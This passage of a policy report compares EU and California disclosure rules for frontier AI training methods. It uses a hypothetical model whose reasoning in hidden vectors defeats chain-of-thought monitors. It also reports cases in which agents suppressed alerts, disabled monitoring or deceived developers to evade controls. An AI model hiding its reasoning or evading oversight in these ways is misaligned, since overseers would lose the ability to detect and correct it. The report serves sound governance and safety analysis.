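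The purpose given in the sample, "to align the model with human values", describes only what the developer intended. A researcher needs to know what was rewarded, since the faults that Yan and Hewitt planted were differences between the intention and the reward. The sample also doesn't mention reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is how developers now teach models much of their reasoning. A company that copied the sample's level of detail would have no reason to say whether it graded the chain of thought.

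The sample answer doesn't cover everything in the instructions above it, and a company that has made unusual design choices should describe them. Still, the Commission has accepted a Code that includes the sample as an illustration, so it would be awkward for the AI Office to fine a signatory for an equally general answer about an equally ordinary model.

### Precise numbers, general methods

The AI Office is entitled to much more precise figures for computation. The company must give the number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.4×10^25, and explain how it measured or estimated them. It must report the amount of data in the same way, and give the training time in both calendar days and days of chip use. National authorities get rougher versions of these figures. For the model in the test case, the AI Office would receive a figure of 3.0×10^26 operations, and a national authority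 would receive 10^26.

A reader can therefore distinguish a model trained with 2.4×10^25 operations from one trained with 2.5×10^25, a difference of about 4%, but may not be able to tell whether a developer graded its model's reasoning or only the answers. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because operations have a unit and the EU's systemic-risk threshold depends on them, while training methods have no unit. But the Form also has no entry for whether any reward depended on the chain of thought, or for how many steps a model can take between words, although both questions can have short, exact answers.

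Even a precise figure for computation can omit what an alignment researcher needs. The Form has a single total for training, with no division between pretraining and post-training, so OpenAI could report that total to two significant figures without disclosing the amount of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's reviewer lacked that number when trying to estimate an upper limit on the damage from OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought.

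### Who can see the answers

Downstream providers should receive the entries meant for them without asking. The company keeps the entries meant for authorities until the AI Office requests them, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, written by a group with Oliver as chair and Bommasani as vice-chair, explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's tasks at that time.

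The Act already limits officials to requesting what is strictly necessary, but the Code applies that limit to each item in the Form. If the AI Office is investigating a break-in, a company could object that the Office needs only the entries on distribution and use, not those on training. The objection would be weaker if officials were checking whether the company had met its documentation duty, because they would have to read the documentation to find out. A request to check that the documentation is complete, though the least specific, is therefore the most useful for discovering an unfamiliar training method.

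Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must also publish contact details for requests. A downstream provider can ask for information beyond the form's entries for downstream providers if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. Suppose a bank buys access to the model in the test case, intending to monitor its reasoning, and finds almost nothing to read. If the bank asked why, the developer would have to tell it enough to understand the limitation, but could invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining how it trained the model.

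Independent researchers have no such right. Measure 1.2 only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation, so a company that briefly considers publishing its training entries and decides against it has done what the Code encourages.

Little evidence suggests that signing the Code has led companies to publish more about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave signatories an average of 11.2 points more than other companies, but most of the gap came from disclosures about what happens after a model's release. The researchers thought the EU's rules had had minimal effect so far, because the Code appeared midway through their work and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Companies also chose whether to sign, so the comparison does not isolate the Code's effect. A company may also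 have written much better documentation for the AI Office than it has published.

### Updates and old versions

Under Measure 1.1, the company must complete the documentation by the time it places the model on the market. It must then update the documentation after relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model was placed on the market, which is 1 September 2037 for the model in the test case.

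Old versions could be valuable after a mistake. A developer that discovered in 2028 that it had accidentally graded its model's reasoning would have to correct the entry if the mistake made it wrong, but would also have to keep the original. An investigator could compare the two, find out when the company changed its account, and ask what it knew at the time. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the information for quality and protect it from unintended alterations. A conscientious company might therefore check the entry against samples of what the graders saw, but the Code does not require that check or any check by an outsider.

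The duty to update can also lapse when another company changes the model. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If a company takes an open model trained with 3×10^25 operations and uses another 5×10^24 to teach it to reason in vectors, it has used only a sixth of the original amount. It would ordinarily not have to provide documentation, even though it has removed the readable reasoning. The original provider does not have to document the change either.

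### Two answers for the test case

Suppose the developer in the test case has signed the Code. Its training team could write this under "Design specifications of the training process":

> We train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a large and varied body of text. In post-training, we use human preferences and reinforcement learning to make it more helpful, safer and better at complex reasoning. We also use our own methods to make reasoning more efficient.

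Or it could write this, with figures invented for the example:

> In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, we teach it to reason without writing. Before it produces a word, the network feeds its internal vector back in as its next input for up to 300 steps. We chose this method because it halves the computation per answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks rewards correct final answers, and human preferences shape the tone and safety of the final text. No part of training scores the vectors. We cannot read the reasoning between words, and our only check on it is a classifier meant to detect deceptive plans from the vectors.

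The second answer has about 100 words, a quarter of the recommended length. It would satisfy the Form if the company also filled in "Decision rationale" properly. Its last sentence goes beyond what the entry requires. An alignment researcher who read the answer would know which behaviour to test and could ask to see how well the classifier works.

The first answer is true and at least as informative as the official sample, but it should fail because "efficiency improvements" does not describe a key design choice, that the model reasons in vectors. An official who asked for the file would probably accept the answer anyway, because only someone who already suspected that the model has a loop would notice the omission.

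The company could also disclose the loop only to authorities. Of the four entries, downstream providers receive only "Model architecture", for which the Form's example is "a transformer architecture", the standard design for language models. If the new model is also a kind of transformer, the company could write exactly that and describe the loop under "Design specifications of the model". Twenty words would have been enough to tell downstream providers about the loop, for example "a transformer that can feed its internal state back in before writing a word".

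In the variant with 6×10^25 operations, only the figure for computation changes. The company could use either answer again.

### Whether short answers are enough

There are decent reasons to keep the entries short. The Form is for every provider of a general-purpose model, including small firms whose models are far below the threshold for systemic risk, and a long report on each new version would require staff they may not have. Companies also worry that a leaked account of a successful training method could save a rival months of experiments, and officials cannot leak details that were never written down. The AI Office can also ask for more information. On this view, the Form works as an index that officials use to find anything unusual and send questions about it.

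That last argument fails for the first answer, because a summary that leaves out the unusual part gives officials nothing to ask about. They must also show that any further questions are strictly necessary, which is difficult when they don't know what is missing. The work involved is a stronger objection for a ten-person company than for one with $2 billion in revenue, whose engineers could write the second answer in an afternoon. As for secrets, researchers have already published the basic idea of looping a model's vectors, and the second answer leaves out the valuable part, which is how to make such training work at scale.

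The length therefore matters less than whether the company has to answer a specific question. Two more entries, one on whether training scored the reasoning and one on how far the model can reason without readable text, would add a few words to each file. Annex XI arguably covers both already, as design choices, so the Commission would not need to amend the Act's annexes first. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, before the model in the test case goes on sale. But the new version would apply only to companies that sign it, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

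## The Code of Practice's safety reports on the most capable models

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must describe how the company trained the model and how this differs from the training of its other models. The AI Office receives the training entries in a company's Model Documentation Form only if it requests them, but companies must send the Model Report without a request. Of the EU's rules on AI models, this one comes closest to requiring developers to report new training methods on their own initiative.

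The Code's safety and security chapter covers few models. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models the chapter covered in July 2025.

### Who files a report, and when

The leading developers that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to file Model Reports. Most of the smaller signatories do not, because they have no model with systemic risk. The European Commission still lets such companies sign the Safety and Security chapter, and expects them to say which models they will apply it to.

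xAI, which signed only this chapter, has made no commitment to complete the Form, but it has committed itself to describing its training methods to the AI Office in Model Reports.

Kroet reported that Meta refused to sign the Code because it believes the Code restricts innovation. Like DeepSeek and Alibaba, Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act, but the Act does not mention a Model Report. The European Commission expects to ask non-signatories extra questions, which may cover changes they make to a model over its lifetime. Officials may therefore learn of a new method at Meta, though they would probably have to ask about it.

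A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report explaining why it released the model and how the model changes the wider risks. The interim report does not have to describe the training method, so the AI Office may receive that description three weeks after the public gets the model.

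The company must provide the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. It cannot black out trade secrets, although the Act's confidentiality rules apply to the officials who read the report. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

### What the report must cover about training

Measure 7.1 in the European Commission's final text requires a "high-level description" of the model's architecture and behaviour. The description must also cover "how the model has been developed, including its training method and data". The company must explain how the model differs in these respects from others it has put on the market.

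The comparison is the most valuable part. A company can describe two models in the same general terms, such as "pretrained on text and improved with reinforcement learning", but it cannot explain how their training differs without naming something that changed. An official who has never heard of reasoning in vectors could learn from this comparison that a company has started using it. The official could then request the relevant entries in the Form, with a good reason for needing them.

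The comparison has gaps, however. It covers only the company's models on the market, so a developer releasing its first model has nothing to compare. It also does not reveal methods the company already used in its previous model, even if no other company uses them. And because the comparison need only be "high-level", a company could write a sentence such as "we made the model's reasoning more efficient".

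The Code does not set a length for the description. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, considers the same problem for another item in Measure 7.1, the account of how the company intends the model to behave. Chan argues that this account should include every detail that could significantly affect the risks, because the AI Office needs it to judge whether the company's safety measures suit those risks.

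The same argument would apply to training. A training loop that hides a model's reasoning makes it harder to notice that the model is escaping human control, which is one of the four risks every signatory has to assess, so the company should mention the loop. If it relies on reading the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, it should also disclose whether training scored that reasoning. But the argument is weaker for training because the Code requires only a high-level description of it, whereas companies must "specify" the model's principles, which Chan takes to mean stating them in detail. Chan's reading also does not bind the AI Office.

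Chan suggests that officials look for omissions by comparing the report with other evidence, such as the company's advertisements. They could look for omissions about training in the same way. For example, if a company advertised a model that reasons at half the usual cost, an official could ask what had changed.

The AI Office can request more detail under Measure 10.1, but mostly about other subjects. A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and how it fits into AI systems. The measure is meant to cover the extra items that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk, but it refers to safety measures where Annex XI refers to "alignment and fine-tuning". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety measure, but reinforcement learning on mathematics usually is not. A signatory could therefore describe the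 refusal training in detail and the mathematics training only in general terms.

### Less readable reasoning and future plans

Several other parts of the Model Report could reveal a new method. Under Measure 7.5, the report must contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether the model materially changes the systemic risks companies must manage. Examples in the European Commission's text include information that "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" and a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities.

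Both examples fit a model that loops its vectors, and the first also covers a model whose reasoning became harder to read by accident. Under Measure 7.5, the company would have to report the loss of readable reasoning, but not necessarily what caused it. Training techniques appear among the examples only where they make it easier to spread training across sites.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe the limitations of its safety measures. The Code's example is when training on bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to identify. Grading a model's chain of thought can have this effect, so a company that did this and then used the chain of thought to monitor the model should report the grading under this measure. A company can only report grading it knows about, and Anthropic did not know for a long time that it had graded chains of thought by mistake.

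The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The measure does not expressly require the samples to include chains of thought, but an official who found answers without any reasoning might ask why it was missing.

Finally, the company has to describe in general terms the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office could therefore learn about a new method before training starts, although the Code allows the company to change its plans.

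GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for these measures. OpenAI has signed the chapter, so it had to send the AI Office a full Model Report within about three weeks of releasing Astra in the EU. If Astra has a "looped" design, the report should have described it. OpenAI's public statement that Astra writes out less of its reasoning also falls under Measure 7.5. Yet the Commission was still seeking information that autumn about press reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Model Report may have been too vague to settle the question, or officials may have read it and wanted to know more.

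The Commission can follow up without a formal request. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice, and these have been under way since 2025. Officials could have learned a good deal about training methods in these talks without anyone outside them knowing.

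### When a new method requires an updated report

A new model needs its own description in a Model Report, whatever training method the company used. The duty is less clear when a company applies a new method to a model it already sells. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, "such as through further post-training", but not a change of training method in itself.

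Suppose a company retrains a chatbot to reason in vectors instead of text, and its test scores stay the same. If the original report cited a monitor that reads the chain of thought as a reason to accept the risks, that reason no longer holds, and the company must update the report. If the report relied only on the model being too weak to cause serious harm, the company could argue that nothing relevant has changed.

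When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. It must send the AI Office the updated report and a log explaining what changed and why within five business days of approving the update. The updated report must again cover the training method and how it differs from those used for the company's other models.

A company that discovers an old training error has more time to update its safety report. The Code says it should complete the update within a "reasonable" period after it learns of the grounds for one. Accidentally grading a model's chain of thought would be such a ground if it made the original risk assessment materially inaccurate. OpenAI reported that its own accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, so it could have concluded that no update was needed.

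Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update for a model if its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if they plan to release a more capable model within a month.

One part of the Code, Measure 1.3, mentions changes in how a company develops models. It concerns the company's safety framework, which is its general account of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must reassess the framework if its development practices will change materially and it can reasonably foresee that this will make a model's risks unacceptable. A company that believes its new method is safe does not meet the second condition. When a company does reassess its framework, the AI Office receives only the updated framework, not the assessment.

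### Models treated as no riskier than an earlier one

The chapter has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The company makes this claim separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- The company cannot reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
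- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A company whose claim succeeds can be exempt from independent outside testing, six-monthly updates and a public summary, but it must still produce a Model Report that describes the training method and justifies the claim.

A new training method does not automatically rule out the claim, because the third condition lists architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safety measures as examples of relevant differences, but not training. A loop should count as a difference in architecture. The loop should usually rule out the claim for the risk that humans lose control of the model, because it removes reasoning that a monitor could have read. The company might still make the claim for the risk of biological attacks, since a looped model with the same knowledge may be no more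 useful to an attacker.

A change in what training rewards is easier to overlook, because it may not show in the architecture or benchmark scores. The third condition covers only differences the company knows about. The Code requires a safety margin for missing information and measurement errors, but a company that has not looked for a hidden tendency may see no reason to widen that margin.

### What the public can read

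Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safety or security measures less effective. The summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures, but it does not have to include the training method.

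An independent researcher could argue that publishing the method is necessary because outsiders may find faults that the developer missed. The European Commission's text gives this argument some support, since it includes supporting research by academics and independent researchers as an example of how to monitor a released model. But a company can reply that its training method is sensitive commercial information, and that reply would probably succeed, at least for the details.

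It is hard to tell whether companies have published summaries because of the Code, since it does not prescribe a title for them and companies publish similar documents for other reasons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's safety chapter with the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions it compares were older than the final Code, and Meta had published its framework without signing the Code. Anthropic has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as a response to California's SB 53.

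None of this shows that the Code has produced new information about training. A framework covers a company's procedures for managing risk, and the Code does not require it to explain how the company trained any particular model. The public summary of a Model Report would be more likely to include that explanation, but a company's ordinary system card could already meet the requirements for one.

### The test case, date by date

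Suppose again that the developer has signed the Code and all its engineers work outside the EU, so their internal use of the model does not count as placing it on the market.

| Date | What the company must do | What the AI Office learns about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February 2027 | Notify the Commission that the model will have systemic risk | Nothing |
| By 1 March 2027 at the latest | Approve its safety framework, within four weeks of the notification | Little or nothing |
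| 1 March to 31 August 2027 | Keep assessing risks during internal use and report serious incidents | Nothing, unless an incident reveals it |
| 1 September 2027 | Deliver the Model Report, or an interim report | The method, or only its effects on the wider risks |
| 22 September 2027 | Deliver the full report if the company used the extra 15 business days | The method |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the report if the model has changed and is still among the company's most capable | Any changes to the method |

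During the six months of internal use, the company must decide that the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to send the AI Office its reasons. If the model caused a serious cybersecurity breach in May, the company would have five days from learning of the model's involvement to submit a first report identifying the model. The company could leave its analysis of why the model behaved as it did for a final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

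The AI Office might learn of the method earlier if the company already sold another model. Suppose the company filed a Model Report on that model on 1 October 2026. It would have had to describe the techniques it planned to use on the model between then and the following April. If it planned to add the loop to that model, it should have disclosed this in the report, four months before training ended. If it was training a new model from scratch, it could have left the loop out of the report, but it would still have had to describe how more advanced models might differ in their capabilities and tendencies.

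The full report on the new model should explain that it reasons in vectors, whereas earlier models reasoned in words, and how this change affects efficiency and monitoring. If the company relies on a classifier to detect deceptive plans in the vectors, it must describe the classifier and its limitations. A high-level description might not mention that the model can take 300 steps between words, or that no part of training scored the vectors. Those details belong in the Form, which the AI Office would now know to request.

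The smaller model, trained with 6×10^25 operations, needs the same report by the same dates. But a more efficient method may produce a model that takes less computation to train without being more capable, so the company has a better chance of meeting the benchmark condition for a "similarly safe" model. The loop should still rule out the claim that the model is similarly safe for loss of control. If the AI Office accepted that claim for every risk, the company would not have to publish a summary.

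If the company did publish a summary, an independent researcher might learn about the loop indirectly. The summary has to describe the model's safety measures, and a classifier that reads internal vectors would suggest that the model reasons in them. The company could remove that detail if publishing it would help the model or an attacker evade the classifier.

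## California's SB 53

The company in the test case must publish a report on its model by the day it starts selling the model in California, but the report does not have to describe how the model was trained.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier models. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York later adopted similar wording.

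The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The company in the test case, with $2 billion in revenue, is a large frontier developer.

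### What the transparency report contains

The database entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. Under section 22757.12(c)(1), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has seven entries:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
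- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A company could fill in all seven items from its marketing material. None covers the training method, data or computation. They also leave out the model's architecture, which the EU requires providers to give downstream companies.

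Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their frontier AI framework, which is their published account of how they manage such risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

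A developer can put all this in a system card, and the law encourages but does not require it to publish more. The company in the test case could write this:

> We released the model on 1 September 2027. It supports 40 languages and produces text. We intend it for research, programming and office work, under our usage policy. We assessed the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and judged them acceptable. One outside evaluator tested the model for two weeks. We reviewed our safeguards before release, as our framework requires.

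This touches on all eleven items when combined with a web address and a contact form. Even a risk assessment summary ten times as long could leave out whether the model reasons in words or in vectors, though the Attorney General might object that one sentence is too short.

### Indirect ways to learn about the method

A training method is most likely to appear in the risk assessments. As in an EU Model Report, a company that cites a chain-of-thought monitor as a safeguard should say whether it scored the reasoning during training. The company in the test case would have to cite something else, such as its classifier for vectors. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU Code's example about a less legible chain of thought, so the company can decide how much to explain.

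The "other steps" a company must report depend on what it has promised in its framework. The ten subjects a framework must cover include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, but not training methods. A company could still promise in its framework never to score a model's chain of thought. SB 53 would then require it to keep that promise and to summarise in its transparency reports what it did to keep it. An accident like Anthropic's would break the promise and expose the company to a penalty. A company that promises nothing about training avoids that risk, which is a good reason to keep a framework vague. A company can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

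The framework must also explain the company's own test for when a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. If the test counts only large gains in capability, the company could retrain a chatbot to reason in vectors without publishing a new report. A test that also counts any loss of readable reasoning would require one. The new report would need only the same eleven items, but researchers would know that something had changed and could test the new version.

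### What a company may redact

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years after publication.

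An alignment researcher would learn a good deal from a note such as "we have removed a description of how the model reasons between words, which is a trade secret." But no entry requires the company to describe its training method, so it can easily avoid writing such a note by leaving the method out from the start. It would then have no redaction to justify and no unredacted text to keep.

SB 53 also gives officials no specific right to see the unredacted text. The Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted text.

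### Confidential summaries about internal use

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

In the test case, staff start using the model on 1 March 2027, so the Office of Emergency Services should receive the first summary by about June. If all the company's engineers work outside the EU, the AI Office may not receive its Model Report until September. California could therefore learn about the model three months before the AI Office, but it would probably learn less, because the company only has to summarise its risk assessment, whereas the Model Report must describe the training method. The company might mention in the summary that nobody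 can read the model's reasoning, or it might conclude that the risk is low because the model has no access to sensitive systems. Unlike the Commission under Article 91, the Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to demand further details.

Few people will read the summaries about internal use. The Office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public cannot request the summaries under the California Public Records Act because they are exempt. The Office and the Attorney General may pass reports of safety incidents and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention the summaries. The Office's annual report to the Legislature, which starts in 2027, covers only incidents. An official who learned from a summary that a company had begun training models to reason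 in vectors would have no clear authority to tell legislators, let alone researchers.

The Legislature justified this secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internally used models public. Legislators removed that requirement, but business groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them.

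A serious incident could bring information out sooner, because frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state has pointed to an admission by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether such behaviour counts depends on how deceptive the agents were and how much risk it revealed. Even if it counts, the report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer does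 not have to explain what in the training might have caused it.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. A false account of training breaks these rules only if it bears on one of those subjects.

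This could still matter for the looped model. If the company claimed that it "monitors the model's reasoning for signs of deception", readers would probably assume that someone or something could read the reasoning. The Attorney General could call the claim misleading if the only monitor was an unreliable classifier, so the company would be safer saying nothing about monitoring.

The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company cites its chain-of-thought monitor as a safeguard and states that training never scored the model's reasoning, then discovers that some of the training did. Whether the original statement was reasonable might depend on whether anyone had looked at samples of what the graders saw. Once the company knows about the error, it can't repeat the statement in good faith.

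The whistleblower rules mainly protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. A member of the safety team who knew that the classifier missed most deceptive plans could have good grounds to report it.

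An engineer who built the loop would probably fall outside these rules. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations, but keeping a training method secret does not violate SB 53. The engineer would need evidence of an actual violation, such as a misleading claim about monitoring. Outside testers have less protection under SB 53 because legislators removed contractors from the bill. The rules also do not protect an employee who goes to an independent researcher or a journalist.

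Large frontier developers must run an internal channel where employees can raise such concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who raised them, and inform officers and directors every quarter. Reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about these reports each year. This information might show that several employees had complained about monitoring, but it probably wouldn't identify the company whose training had caused the problem.

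### How a more efficient method escapes

A developer must count the operations used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications to determine whether the model passes 10^26 operations. If a company uses 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and SB 53 applies. Without this rule, the company could stay below the threshold by moving more of its training into the later stages.

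The rule prevents a company from splitting up the computation, but it does not account for a method that needs less of it. In the variant of the test case, the new method cuts the computation by a factor of five, which takes the model below the threshold. If the same reduction held for larger models, SB 53 would not cover a model built with the new method even if the old method would have needed almost 5×10^26 operations to build it.

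What remains of the company's duties depends on whether it has also trained a different model above the threshold.

| Duty or protection | Test case: 3×10^26 operations | Variant: 6×10^25, no other frontier model | Variant: 6×10^25, and another frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | No | Yes, for the other model |
| Transparency report on this model | Yes | No | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No | Only for the other model |
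| SB 53 protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from this model | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size.

Distillation creates a similar gap because the definition does not mention the computation used to train the "teacher" model. A company could keep a teacher above the threshold for internal use and sell only a "student" below it. It would need a framework and would have to send summaries about the teacher, but arguably would not have to publish a transparency report on the model its customers use. SB 53 also does not require companies to publish their computation totals, so outsiders often cannot check which models it covers.

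The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned legislators in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing two days before the final vote, that more efficient training may reduce the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. To address this, the law requires the Department of Technology to conduct an annual review, the first due by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the committee, the department may propose criteria based on capabilities instead of computation.

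A capability test could cover the efficient model, but it would conflict with other goals of the review. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let companies know before training whether they are covered. A company can plan how much computation it will use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. A lower threshold, say 5×10^25 operations, would meet these goals better and would also cover the efficient model. But it would cover weaker models made by older methods too, and the next improvement in efficiency could again put a model below the threshold.

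The Department of Technology can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but now the Legislature has to pass an amendment. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk. The department's review also covers only the three definitions, so a new definition of "frontier model" would not add the training method to the transparency report.

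### Enforcement since January 2026

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.05% of the test-case company's revenue. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its seven entries faces no penalty under SB 53.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

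The Hugging Face break-in that summer led both OpenAI and California's attorney general to act. By 24 August, OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company.

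Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but his two main claims rest on laws older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support that claim. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

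According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the Attorney General also accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the state is right, even a subpoena can leave officials without a full list of incidents, which is much easier to compile than an account of what each stage of training rewarded.

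### Why the duties are light

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shaped SB 53. The earlier bill would have required safety protocols before training began and yearly outside audits, and it would have imposed large penalties for harm. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 carries out some of the report's recommendations. The Legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to inform the public about serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

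Legislators also made concessions to opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "very light-touch".

Anthropic supported the bill because it would make existing good practice compulsory. The company argued that without such a law, competition might push AI companies to disclose less. This is a reasonable case for a minimum standard, but a law based on what companies already publish will not make them disclose much that they now keep secret.

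Critics thought the minimum was too low. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, summed up the duties in *Fortune* as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. Business groups objected that the revenue limit placed too few demands on small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They also wanted companies to be free to leave out trade secrets without justifying each redaction.

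Most arguments for a light law are arguments against telling companies how to build their models or making them pay for audits. They are not reasons to exempt a company with $2 billion in revenue from writing a paragraph on how it trained a model. Trade secrets are a better reason, but the redaction rule already protects them. If the transparency report had an entry for the training method, a company could still redact the sensitive parts, but it would normally have to disclose that it had done so.

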